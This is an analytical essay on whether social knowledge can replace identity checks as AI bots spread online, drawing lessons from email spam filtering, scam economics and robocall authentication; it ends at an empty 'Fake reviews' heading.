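# Can social knowledge replace identity checks online when bots are common? The trust-erosion argument

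## The argument that people will learn to discount platforms full of bots

Most social media platforms, forums and comment sections let strangers talk without proving who they are. That openness has always attracted fake accounts, and language models have made them cheap to run and hard to spot. A synthetic account, or bot, presents itself as a person but is run mainly by software. Operators use bots to sell things, run scams, or make an opinion look more popular than it is. Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for cases where one party gains influence by controlling many accounts that look like separate people.

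There are two broad ways to cope. Identity verification is a formal check of the account holder. Social knowledge is what people know about whom to trust from acquaintance, reputation, vouching and shared experience, without any formal check. The trust-erosion argument is a claim about how far social knowledge can stand in for identity verification, and it has five steps:

1. Synthetic accounts become common on a platform.
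2. Users learn this, from the news or from meeting bots themselves.
3. They give less weight to everything that unknown accounts post there, because some of those accounts may be synthetic. This lower weight is the platform discount.
4. Bots now sway fewer readers, so running them pays less.
5. With less manipulation to stop, formal identity checks become less necessary.

The argument's early steps are fairly easy to grant. The polling firm Global Strategy Group reports in *The “Dead Internet Theory” Is Looking Less Theoretical* that 59% of voters believe AI often shapes the content they see online. That content is a much wider category than accounts that pretend to be people, so the figure doesn't show how common voters think bots are. The discounting attitude is also older than the current wave of AI. In January 2020, a commenter named John wrote under Bruce Schneier's essay *Artificial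 Personas and Public Discourse* that he did not believe human propagandists and so was unsure why AI ones would convince him.

Step 4 depends on what the operator wants. An operator who wants to persuade fails when readers stop listening, but one who wants to stop a conversation from working succeeds when readers give up on the comments. Schneier, a security writer, thought in 2020 that bots had probably not changed the result of the 2016 US presidential election, but that artificial personas could drown out debate even if they never tilted it. Guggenberger and Salib (2023), in *From Fake News to Fake Views*, similarly warned weeks after ChatGPT's release that an endless supply of plausible opinions from fake pundits could crowd out the real ones. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, adds that once everyone knows fakes are common, a person incriminated by genuine evidence can call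 it fake. So discounting makes persuasion less effective and may well make noise and denial more effective.

Step 5 has a different problem in that it doesn't follow from the other four. An identity check makes it harder for bots to fool readers, and it also gives readers some reason to listen to real people they don't know. Readers who discount every unknown account can do without the protection from bots, but they also end up ignoring those real people. If the discounting works very well, people whom nobody knows yet might want a formal check more than before, because it would be their only way to get a hearing.

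### What people mean by social knowledge and by verification

Social knowledge can refer to three abilities that are easily confused. The first is discounting a whole platform, which requires only a rough idea of the base rate, the share of all accounts or items that are synthetic. The second is recognising individual bots, which is much harder because it requires cues that separate a particular bot from a particular person. A reader who judges a real person or authentic item to be synthetic has made a false positive. Many people's separate suspicions and checks can also combine into a shared judgement that an account is fake, which is called collective detection. The third ability is relying on people one knows. A reader who listens only to friends, regulars on a small forum and anyone those people vouch for doesn't need to detect anything, as long as the acquaintance is real.

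Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Someone who is bad at spotting bots may still know that a comment section is mostly junk. Having good friends doesn't help a person tell whether the 400 strangers commenting on a news story are real. The trust-erosion argument requires only that people discount the platform, though much of its appeal comes from how well people manage among friends.

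"Verification" can also mean several things. A check may establish that an account holder is human, that the holder has only one account, or who the holder legally is. Proof of humanity alone leaves a large gap, because an operator can pass the check in person, hand the account to software, and then do the same with another account. A limit of one account per person prevents most of this, but it requires a system that keeps a record of who has already signed up. Legal identification makes speakers answerable for what they post but removes their anonymity, which Schneier considers essential to political debate, particularly for speakers from disadvantaged groups. In 2020 he saw no system that both protected privacy and could serve billions of users. Personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is a real person without revealing which one, are an attempt to build such a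 system.

Which check matters depends on the use. Friends chatting need none of them. Counting opinions calls for a check that each person is counted only once, and a legal name adds almost nothing to that check.

### Alexander's case against panic

In a 2023 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a long, optimistic case, with dated predictions. He first argues that mass-producing disinformation would not make people see much more of it. The writer Alex Berenson already produces far more arguments against Covid vaccines than most people will ever read. Media coverage and reading habits limit how many of those arguments reach a given person, and a million bots writing like Berenson would change neither.

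Alexander worries more about bots that contact people personally. In his "Medium Bad Scenario", bots turn up in people's replies and private messages, pose as friendly strangers and patiently answer every objection. In the "Very Bad Scenario", half of a person's online friends, including some they have known for years, are secretly propaganda bots. Nearly everything these bots post is good, but occasionally one mentions a grandmother who died right after her vaccination. Alexander expects this to happen to a very limited degree or not at all.

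His main reason is that people already have social filters. As a well-known blogger, he meets many people who feign shallow friendship to win his support, and he ignores almost all of them. He engages with people he knows, people some community at least vaguely vouches for, and people who have said interesting things before. Other well-known people accept replies only from accounts they follow. Ordinary users have sorted themselves into village-like communities, and he thought off-the-shelf chatbots probably couldn't copy those communities' jargon and standards of discussion. He concedes that some people answer every bad-faith stranger in their replies, and calls this a hole in his picture.

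The point about jargon has weakened the most. Ferrara describes operators tuning models to imitate the style of a particular institution or community, which removes the cues that would otherwise make its members suspicious. The point about follow lists has held up better because it doesn't depend on bots writing badly.

Alexander also considers technical filters. CAPTCHAs might keep working for a while, if only because bot operators can't afford to run the best AI on all of them. After that, sites could ask for proof of humanity, perhaps by having Google or Facebook confirm that an account has received plenty of normal-looking messages over many years. Failing that, they could charge for accounts. A bot operator can pay for one account but not for thousands, and moderators would notice a single account that writes to thousands of people. Alexander doesn't insist that any of these will work,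 but he argues that well before everyone logs off, platforms will have strong reasons to impose even draconian measures, and users to accept them.

Alexander therefore only partly fits the trust-erosion view. He thinks social filters provide most of the protection against bots, and he expects formal checks to arrive if those filters fail. He worries less that no workable check exists than that companies and governments will use bots as an excuse to take away people's privacy.

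Alexander's next reason is fear of backlash. If he learned that a friend he had talked to every day for a year was a bot that Pepsi ran to sell him Pepsi, he would never buy another can. Anger at a political cause would be less reasonable, since one dishonest group of hackers doesn't make communism false, but he doubts that people who feel betrayed would be so fair. This deterrent depends on detection, though, because a bot that nobody unmasks provokes no backlash. Backlash can also hurt real supporters of a cause. In Alexander's own example, Israel has had volunteers support it in comment sections, and he knows of the programme because commenters accuse anyone who speaks up for Israel there of belonging to it. At least some of the people accused must simply hold that opinion.

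He guesses that the side with more people and more institutional support will probably deploy propaganda bots first, so these bots may do more to entrench establishment views than to spread fringe ones. He also guesses that most bots will promote crypto scams rather than propaganda.

He does expect fewer chance friendships. A woman he didn't know once messaged him on Facebook, and he was about to block her as obvious spam when she added that she had read his blog. They had a good conversation. As chatbots improve, he expects to block more people in that position and to be slower to befriend or debate anyone he knows only by a name and a profile picture. Discounting the platform would then affect real people too, though he thinks the effect may be small.

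For 2030 he gave these odds:

- 95% that fewer than one in ten of his readers will report having had a good friend for more than a month who turned out to be a chatbot, or whom they strongly suspect of having been one.
- 85% that his readers' median estimate of the share of secret chatbots among the accounts they follow on Twitter will be 5% or less, and 60% that it will be 1% or less.
- 90% that humans will write most of the top ten politics blogs on the publishing platform Substack, leaving out the unclear cases.
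- 45% that AI will still be unable to write posts as good as one of his own at the 75th percentile.

The predictions about friends and followed accounts depend on what readers believe, and readers would report a bot they never suspected as a human friend. Alexander could therefore win both bets even if the Very Bad Scenario had come true and worked perfectly. The predictions also concern people his readers have chosen to follow or befriend, so even if he won fairly, we would learn little about strangers in the replies. The 45% is another problem for his argument, because it means he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would match his better posts by 2030, and one of his grounds for letting a stranger through is that they have said something interesting. He partly answers this by noting that a bot good enough to be a valued friend or debating partner would also bring real benefits,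 but he declines to guess how the benefits and harms would balance out.

### Logging off, or moving somewhere else

Alexander was replying to Philosophy Bear, a left-wing blogger who sees bots as a class issue. Bear argues that running many bots costs money, so the wealthy will run the most, and that fees meant to keep bots out will also exclude poorer people. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bear urges readers to log off and start building ties and organisations offline at once. Under this proposal, people would use social knowledge, but only by leaving the platform. Schneier had reached a similar conclusion in 2020, when he wrote that any solution would have to be nontechnical and that people should again prioritise face-to-face conversation. He admitted that this seemed completely unrealistic at the time.

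*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a supposedly AI-only social network where people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments. Schneier quotes, as mostly right, an account of a harsher forecast, which Juergen Nittner II calls the "LOL WUT Theory". AI becomes so accessible that anyone can use it, then so good that nobody can reliably tell what is fake. Ordinary people then realise that they can trust nothing they see online, and at that point the internet "stops being useful for anything except entertainment".

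A commenter who signs as Gaxx objected that this assumes a strange lack of discernment. Gaxx granted that AI content may well swamp social media and comment sections until nobody can pick out the truth there, but argued that it can't rewrite every site, and that people will choose between online spaces instead of sifting through everything in any one of them. In the same thread, K.S. thought that source, tone and eloquence were no longer enough for deciding whom to take seriously, and already dismissed wordy answers as probable AI. Gert-Jan replied that source still works as well as it ever did, and that judging people by tone and eloquence had always been unreliable and at worst discriminatory.

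Blog comments are not evidence of how most people behave, but Gaxx has found a real gap in the forecast. It moves from "nobody can tell which items are fake" to "nobody can trust anything online", which follows only if trust comes from inspecting items. A reader who trusts a newspaper's own site or a friend's address isn't inspecting anything. But Gaxx defends the internet by giving up on the places where strangers talk to each other, and those are the places where anyone would want an identity check. Nittner, who was evidently still using Twitter and Substack, returned to the thread in September 2026 to report that his feeds on both were filling with entertaining material he found harder and harder to tell from reality. He wanted an AI that would check what he was viewing and tell him what was fake.

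### Why people might adjust well

The best psychological ground for optimism comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), in which Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five co-authors claim that humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Speakers want to influence their listeners, and a falsehood will often do that better than the truth. If listening did people more harm than good, they would eventually have stopped. They haven't, so they must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from communication on average.

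Their analogy is a walk down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without fear of collision because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when someone lurches towards them. If readers treat a platform the same way, they should become more vigilant as bots become more common, which is step 3 of the trust-erosion argument.

But vigilance towards a source works best when the source has a history. Sperber and colleagues mention that vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on the alarm calls of an individual that has raised false alarms before. They can do this because they know who is calling. When a bot operator's account is discredited, the operator can open another that has no history for users to judge.

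In *The Evolution of Testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian doubts that vigilance ever did much to protect people from deception. He grants that people watch for lies, but research on lie detection has found only a few weak cues to lying and little skill in reading them. Sperber and his co-authors accept that lies are hard to detect from behaviour, but reply that people adjust their trust to the situation, the speaker and the topic. Michaelian thinks the same research counts against that reply too. He argues that communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest, and that deliberate scrutiny works well but takes effort and is rarely used.

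This dispute matters because of bots. If Michaelian is right, readers have depended on a high base rate of honesty, which an operator with ten thousand accounts can lower in an afternoon. His account doesn't imply that readers will notice.

Even on the more hopeful theory, people are poor at judging the opinions of crowds. Sperber and colleagues point out that a widely shared opinion is a good reason for belief only if people came to it independently. Face to face, people often notice when one witness has merely copied another. Across a whole population they mostly don't, and the theory's proponents call vigilance at that scale "short-sighted". Sybil attacks exploit this weakness by making one source look like many independent people. The paper's examples of filtering that works at scale are institutions such as courts, peer review and the certification of doctors, rather than readers' instincts.

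### Why honest strangers might pay

Pessimists can borrow the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers don't. As the designer Frank Chimero retells it, buyers who can't tell the cars apart offer a price somewhere in the middle. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000, a lemon is worth $4,000, and half the cars are good. A buyer will offer about $7,000. Owners of lemons are happy with that, but it's too low for owners of good cars, who start selling elsewhere. Once only a quarter of the cars are good, the offer drops to $5,500, and more owners of good cars leave.

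Lars Doucet applied this to fake people in *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off*. Readers give time and attention instead of money. When they can't tell people from bots, they give everyone the same middling amount of attention, so a real stranger with something to say is treated as a probable bot. On dating apps, he suggests, men who have learned to expect scams will become dismissive and hostile towards real women.

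In both the trust-erosion argument and a market for lemons, people discount what they read on the platform, but different users leave as a result. In the trust-erosion argument, manipulators leave because their returns have fallen, whereas in a market for lemons, honest people leave. The difference in effort seems to favour the more pessimistic lemons account. Another post takes a bot's operator almost no time or money, while a person spends twenty minutes writing a careful reply and so has more reason to quit if everyone gets less attention. But people also post for fun or to help a friend, and don't need strangers to believe them. And the manipulation that takes the most effort, a fake friendship that an operator keeps up for months, may be the first kind to stop being worthwhile.

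Doucet stresses that lemon markets can also be fixed. Used-car buyers could take a car to a mechanic they trusted, and later they got vehicle history reports and certified used cars. Online, he expects proof of humanity to become more valuable and to come either from invitation-only groups where everybody already knows everybody or from big platforms that ask for a passport and driving licence "for your own safety". He thinks the passport checks will themselves drive some people into the private groups. He therefore expects both social knowledge and identity verification to grow while open platforms shrink.

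### What a discounting reader loses

Discounting a platform should help most against faked consensus. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst warn of AI bots that act in concert and can fake majorities. Suppose a proposal draws 1,000 replies, 600 for it and 400 against, and 300 of the 1,000 come from bots. A naive reader sees 60% support. A reader who knows that 300 replies are fake, but not which ones, has to consider every way the fakes could be split between the two sides.

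If all the fakes are in favour, 300 of the 700 humans support the proposal, or 43%. If they are all against, 600 of 700 do, or 86%. In general, when a share s of replies is favourable and a share b is synthetic, human support lies between (s − b)/(1 − b) and s/(1 − b), as long as each side has enough replies to hold all the fakes. The range widens quickly:

| Synthetic replies among 1,000 | Lowest possible human support | Highest possible human support |
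|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 56% | 67% |
| 200 | 50% | 75% |
| 300 | 43% | 86% |
| 400 | 33% | 100% |

The reader can trust the visible majority only if there are fewer fakes than its lead, which is 200 here. If there are more, he can't tell which side is ahead. Discounting the replies usefully protects him from a false consensus, but he no longer knows what people think. A check for uniqueness would restore the count of 700, though people who reply to posts were never a fair sample of the public.

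Knowing how many replies are fake doesn't help him much if he tries to remove them without being able to recognise them. Suppose all 300 fakes are in favour and he removes 300 replies at random. On average, he will remove 90 fake replies and 210 real ones, leaving 420 for and 280 against. That is still 60% in favour, so the fakes distort the result as much as before.

### Lag and overshoot

The argument so far assumes that readers know the share of fakes, but their estimates will usually be wrong. Here b is the true share of fakes and b̂ is readers' estimate of it. Economic models of fake reviews often assume that readers already expect manipulation, but on a real platform b can jump within days, while b̂ changes when someone exposes a bot network or newspapers report it. Detection lag is the time during which b is higher than b̂. Overshoot is the opposite error, with b̂ higher than b.

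Suppose again that there are 1,000 replies, with all 300 fakes in favour, and that the reader knows which side the bots are on and subtracts as many as he thinks there are. True human support is 43%. If he thinks there are no fakes, he estimates 60%, and if he thinks there are 100, he estimates 56%, so the operator still benefits. If he thinks there are 300, his estimate is correct and the operator gains nothing. If a scandal then convinces him that 400 of the replies are fake, his estimate falls to 33%, because he has wrongly discounted 100 of the 300 real supporters as bots.

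Manipulation aimed at persuasion is therefore worthwhile while b exceeds b̂, and readers discount real people too heavily when b̂ exceeds b. An opponent of the proposal might exploit the second error by starting a rumour about bots without running any.

Ferrara similarly contrasts credulity, where people believe convincing fabrications, with cynicism, where they believe nothing, not even true evidence. The measures the paper proposes for future research include "correction latency", the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic, and the burden that false positives put on legitimate people. Both would be useful because the trust-erosion argument requires people to adjust quickly and with little excess distrust. Testing this on an actual platform means finding out whether people noticed the fakes, how late they noticed, whom they then distrusted, and what, if anything,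 restored trust.

Lag is harder to study than overshoot because, almost by definition, nobody complains while it is happening. Once b̂ has overshot, there are plenty of complaints from people who insist they are real but have no way to show it.

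## Email spam and robocalls

Email and the telephone let strangers reach almost anyone at almost no cost, and both are now full of automated junk. Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk. A robocall is a phone call that a machine dials, usually to play a recording. People have kept using email despite the spam, but most Americans no longer answer calls from numbers they don't recognise. Neither medium is quite like a platform full of bots, because most spam doesn't pose as a person the recipient might get to know. But everyone knows about the junk and has had more than twenty years to adjust to it, so the trust-erosion argument should hold here if it holds anywhere.

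### Email users complained and carried on

According to Pew Research Center's *Spam*, which reports a phone survey from June 2003, a quarter of American email users said that spam had made them use email less, and just over half said it had made them trust email less. Among people with personal accounts, 55% sometimes had trouble getting to the messages they wanted to read. The usual defence was to delete spam on sight, which 86% did. Thirty percent feared that their own filters might block incoming mail, and 23% feared that other people's filters might block the mail they sent.

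Pew Research Center's *Spam and Phishing* (2005) and Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) followed the same questions over the next few years:

| Share of US email users who | June 2003 | Feb 2004 | Jan 2005 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use email less because of spam | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| trust email less because of spam | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| say spam makes being online (in 2007, using email) unpleasant or annoying | 71% | 77% | 67% | 63% |
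| have ordered something from an unsolicited email | 7% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

In early 2004 it looked as though people might give up on email. Then the complaints eased, even though spam was growing faster than ever. The filtering company MessageLabs put spam at 40% of all email in 2003 and 73% in 2004, so the number of spam messages per real message roughly quadrupled. Yet 47% of people with a personal account noticed no change over that year, and 22% thought they were getting less.

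Pew Research Center suggested that better filters, more filters or more careful users might be keeping the extra spam out of inboxes. More careful users are an unlikely explanation, because the share of surveyed users who avoided posting their address on websites fell from 69% to 64% between 2003 and 2005, and people had heard hardly any more about spam than before. The share of email users with a filter from their email provider or employer, however, rose from 65% in 2005 to 71% in 2007.

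Slightly more people distrusted email in 2007 than in 2003, but 91% of internet users used it in both years, and fewer than one in five users said that spam had made them use it less. Most people's important mail probably came from colleagues, relatives and companies they already dealt with, and they could go on trusting those senders while distrusting email in general. Knowing the senders is a form of social knowledge, but it helped only once something had removed enough junk for people to find those senders' messages.

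### Blocklists, filters and signatures

Shared blocklists were an early defence. The operator of a blocklist sets up spamtraps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, and lists any computer that writes to them. Mail servers that subscribe to the list then refuse mail from those computers. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) checked one such list against Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam without their owners' knowledge. Of 40,864 hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% were on the list. Most of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half. Detection was very fast and didn't depend on any reader becoming suspicious. This speed also explains why spammers hijack computers, since they need machines that aren't yet listed.

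Statistical filters look at the message itself. Paul Graham's 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* made the Bayesian kind popular. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in messages that users marked as spam and in messages that they kept. Suppose the counts for three words are these:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of real mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 20% | 1% | 20 |
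| discount | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Tuesday | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

A new message contains all three words. The filter starts from the base rate. If 73% of all mail is spam, the odds that a message is spam are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The filter multiplies these odds by the ratio for each word to get 2.7 × 20 × 5 × 0.2 = 54. Odds of 54 to 1 are a probability of about 98%, so a filter with a 95% threshold would junk this message.

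In a pharmacist's mailbox, 20% of the real mail might also contain "pharmacy". That word's ratio would then be 1, and the final odds of spam would be 2.7 to 1, or 73%, which is low enough for the message to get through. A filter that learns from one person's mail can therefore let through messages that a general rule would block.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that words appear independently of each other, but some, such as "pharmacy" and "discount", tend to appear together. The scores are therefore more extreme than they should be, though they still sort mail well. Spammers can also lower a message's score by adding words typical of real mail. Three more words as typical as "Tuesday" reduce the odds of spam from 54 to about 0.43 and the probability to 30%. The padded message gets through until enough users have marked similar ones as spam to shift the counts.

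Ordinary users contributed most by marking messages as spam. When someone clicks "report spam", a large email provider can combine that judgement with millions of others and apply the result to everybody's mail. This is collective detection, with software combining the judgements, and it protects people who have never reported anything and might not have recognised the spam themselves.

Spam filters could block almost all spam. When Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to the Storm botnet's mailing lists, about one pharmacy advertisement in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through about one in 760.

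It's harder to know how much real mail the filters threw away. In 2007, Pew Research Center found that 46% of email users never or almost never looked in their spam folder. If a real message lands there, neither the sender nor the recipient knows it was filtered. This is probably part of why filters reduced complaints about false positives.

Neither blocklists nor word counts stop a sender from lying about who they are. Email's original design lets anyone type anything into the "From" line, so a fraudster can simply write a bank's address there. Three standards now deal with most of this:

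- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server add a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

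DMARC matters because a fraudster can pass SPF and DKIM with a domain of his own while showing the reader the bank's address.

For years these standards were optional. Since February 2024, Google has required all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. They must also offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail and keep users' spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo brought in similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed for its consumer email services in May 2025.

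A spammer can still register a domain and pass all three checks, which establish only that the mail comes from that domain. But complaints now count against the domain, and a new one starts without a good record. The complaint limit therefore combines a formal check with the judgement of ordinary readers, without requiring anyone to identify themselves. A person who writes to a friend from a free account doesn't have to prove anything.

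### What spam earned

Step 4 of the trust-erosion argument is that manipulation brings smaller returns once people discount it. Spam is one of the few kinds of manipulation whose returns researchers have measured directly. The controllers of the Storm botnet sent orders to its hijacked computers through relays, and Kanich and colleagues ran eight of these relays themselves. They changed the links in some of the messages Storm was already sending, and sent no spam of their own. The new links led to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy returned an error when a visitor tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

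Over 26 days, Storm tried to deliver 347.6 million of these pharmacy messages, and mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million. The site had 10,522 visits from people. Of these visitors, 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages Storm tried to deliver. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

Most of the visits probably came through email services with weaker filters than Gmail's, or from people looking in their spam folders. If every service had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the 347.6 million messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of the people who got one would have had to click on it to produce that many visits. The researchers also found many small domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

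At this sales rate, a spammer who paid for delivery would lose money. Delivery reportedly cost just under $80 per million messages. Orders averaged close to $100, and about half of that went to the pharmacy business, so he would need roughly one sale per 625,000 messages to break even. This campaign's rate was about a twentieth of that. Storm still kept sending, and the researchers suspected that its owners were running the campaign themselves on computers that cost them very little. The researchers had altered only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so they guessed that the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day. They strongly warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a tiny sample.

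The surveys suggest that people's learning made spam less effective but didn't end it. The share of email users who had clicked on a link in spam to find out more fell from 33% in 2003 to 23% in 2007, and the share who had bought something fell from 7% to 4%. A business that had to pay for each customer it approached might not survive losing that many buyers. Spammers could send more messages instead, and Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of over 120 billion a day by 2008. They think filters also led spammers to send more, because fewer messages got through. American recipients had the lowest response rate of any country in their data, and recipients in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this came from better filters or better-informed users.

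Spam did a lot of harm despite its low yields. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of damage in the United States for every dollar earned worldwide. They add that the damage would have been much greater if companies hadn't invested in anti-spam technology. Spammers paid almost none of this cost, so it gave them no reason to stop.

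### Why some scammers write implausible messages

Public wariness should do more against manipulation that takes the manipulator a lot of work. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, starts with emails that offer the reader a share in a hidden fortune. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. "Nigerian scam" was already a stock phrase, so anyone trying to get as many replies as possible would presumably have picked a different country.

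Herley argues that an outlandish story helps scammers by putting off sceptical people before they reply. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence, and most people who reply back out before they pay. Suppose that each correspondence takes $50 worth of the scammer's time and that each victim pays $2,000. If a plausible email gets 1,000 replies and 20 payments, he takes in $40,000 but spends $50,000 worth of time, so he loses $10,000. If an outlandish email gets 100 replies and 10 payments, he takes in $20,000 and spends $5,000 worth of time, so he makes $15,000.

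Pursuing everyone is worthwhile for a scammer only if d, the share of people who would end up paying, is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the net gain from each person who pays and C is the cost of pursuing each person who won't. If 1% of people would pay, the net gain from a victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. A scammer who can't meet this condition has to choose targets, and has to be more selective as potential victims become rarer, so he also misses many of those who remain. In one of Herley's examples, when potential victims become ten times rarer, the number caught falls by a factor of a thousand.

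This is the best theoretical support that the history of spam offers for step 4. A modest increase in general wariness can wipe out most of the manipulator's business when each target requires real effort, but it does little when C is close to zero, as with ordinary spam. The first section suggested that long fake friendships might be the first kind of manipulation to become unprofitable, and the model supports this as long as a person has to keep up the friendship. If a language model can handle the correspondence for $1 per target, the plausible email in the example makes $39,000 and the silly one $19,900. The scammer then has a strong incentive to write the plausible one, and readers lose a useful warning sign.

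Discounting also has a limit in this model, because ignoring the email does the scammer no harm, while pretending to be interested wastes his time. Herley points to "scam-baiters", who do this for sport, and proposes more defences that would give scammers plausible but worthless targets.

Herley's account of the Nigerian story is less well supported than the arithmetic. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps inexperienced scammers with little money copy an old format, while a few better ones make most of the profit with stories that don't mention Nigeria.

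### The phone call that nobody answers

People reacted much more drastically to junk calls than to junk email. In July 2020, Pew asked American adults what they generally did when an unknown number called their mobile phone. Only 19% said they answered. Another 67% didn't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% ignored the voicemail too. This platform discount is close to its maximum, and it applies to every caller who isn't in the phone's contact list.

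Pollsters were affected early. The response rate to Pew's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012 and 6% in 2018. Robocalls can't explain all of this decline, because most of it came before they surged in the late 2010s. People were already using caller ID and answering machines to screen out telemarketers. But a polling company's number looks like a robocaller's, and software sometimes labels pollsters' calls as likely spam. Pew has since moved most of its US polling to an online panel, much as honest sellers leave a market for lemons.

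In 2020, Covid contact tracers had to phone strangers to tell them they might be infected, and many didn't pick up. Massachusetts had its tracers' calls show up on caller ID as "MA COVID Team". A caller's good reputation or good reason for calling doesn't help if the person being called doesn't recognize the number.

Calls are also much harder to filter than emails. A filter can examine every word of an email before anyone sees it, but a call has no content until someone answers. While the phone rings, the carrier and the handset can check the number that the caller displays, how the call entered the network and perhaps how many other calls that number has made lately, but they have no words such as "pharmacy" from which to calculate the probability of spam.

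People receiving phone calls also have to decide within seconds whether to answer. A doubtful email can sit in a spam folder for a month, but a blocked call can't be retrieved. Blocking by number works badly because callers can display a false one ("spoofing"). A blocklist may therefore block an innocent person whose number a robocaller used, while the robocaller switches to another. Voicemail partly helps because people can listen to a message before deciding whether to respond. Google's Pixel phones and, since 2025, iPhones can also ask an unknown caller for a name and a reason before the owner decides whether to pick up.

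### Signing calls

American regulators hoped authentication would curb robocalls. A 2019 law, the TRACED Act, called for the rapid introduction of STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for checking caller ID. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, describes how the standards work. The provider that puts a call onto an internet-based network attaches a digital signature containing the provider's name, the caller's number and a grade. An A means the provider knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't confirm that right, and a C means it can confirm only where the call entered its network. The receiving provider checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call.

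STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call loses its signature if any part of its route uses older equipment. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, reported in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025) that only 38.2% of calls still had a signature on arrival, down from a peak of 49.3% in October 2024. The share had risen to 44.4% by its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. These figures come from calls to the company's own customers, so they may not match the national share.

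The largest carriers do much better. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services to carriers, reports that 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers in 2025 had a valid signature, and that 93% of it had A-level attestation. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of traffic was signed. Robocallers can look for the weakest provider, so the national average matters less than it might seem. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that some providers send calls through older equipment to hide that they signed them.

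A signature is also weak evidence of the caller's intent. A robocaller who rents a number legitimately can qualify for an A grade, just as a spammer can pass DMARC with a domain he owns. TNS warned in February 2026 that carriers could no longer be as sure that A-grade calls were legitimate. Unlike a carrier, an email provider can read the message after checking the domain.

Robocalls haven't gone away either. ScamVerify (2026), a scam-checking company that draws on a report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG, puts unwanted calls in the United States at 29.6 billion in 2025, up 15.6% from the year before. That was the most in four years, but only about half of the 58.5 billion in 2019. The figure is second-hand, comes from a company with a commercial interest in the problem, and includes unwanted calls that aren't fraud. If the figures are even roughly right, authentication doesn't explain the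 largest known drop, from 58.5 billion to 45.9 billion, because that happened in 2020, the year before the large carriers had to start signing calls. ScamVerify attributes the drop to the pandemic. More recently, TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that the number of signed robocalls was mostly level.

Robocalls are evidence against the trust-erosion argument. By 2020, four out of five people had stopped answering unknown numbers, yet callers still made tens of billions of unwanted calls a year afterwards. Dialling costs so little that the people who do answer seem to be enough to make the calls worthwhile.

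### Which defence did the work

Most of the correction in email came from filtering. By 2007, users were less annoyed by spam than in 2003 and fewer had cut back on email, although far more spam was in circulation. Their habits had changed too little to explain this, and authentication came too late. DMARC dates from 2012, and the big providers made it compulsory for bulk senders only in 2024. Authentication has mainly made impersonation harder and helped filters link complaints to senders more reliably. Social knowledge helped because people kept trusting the correspondents they knew and because their spam reports trained the filters. The reports may have mattered more, because they also protected people who had learned nothing about spam.

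People defended themselves against robocalls almost entirely with the crudest form of social knowledge, the contact list. Filters had too little information to be effective, and many people had already stopped answering unknown numbers before call signing became compulsory. Answering only known contacts protects people well from strangers who want to cheat them, but it also shuts out pollsters and contact tracers, and people can't tell how many wanted calls they miss.

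The FCC has concluded that formal checks are more necessary, whereas step 5 of the argument would predict that all this refusal has made them less so. In October 2025 it proposed that if a carrier shows a customer that a call has an A grade, it should also have to show the caller's verified identity. In spring 2026 the FCC asked for comments on stricter identity checks for phone companies' customers and proposed tougher standards for the grades. None of these proposals was in force when the FCC set them out in May 2026. They are mostly meant to help honest callers reach people who have stopped answering.

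## Fake reviews

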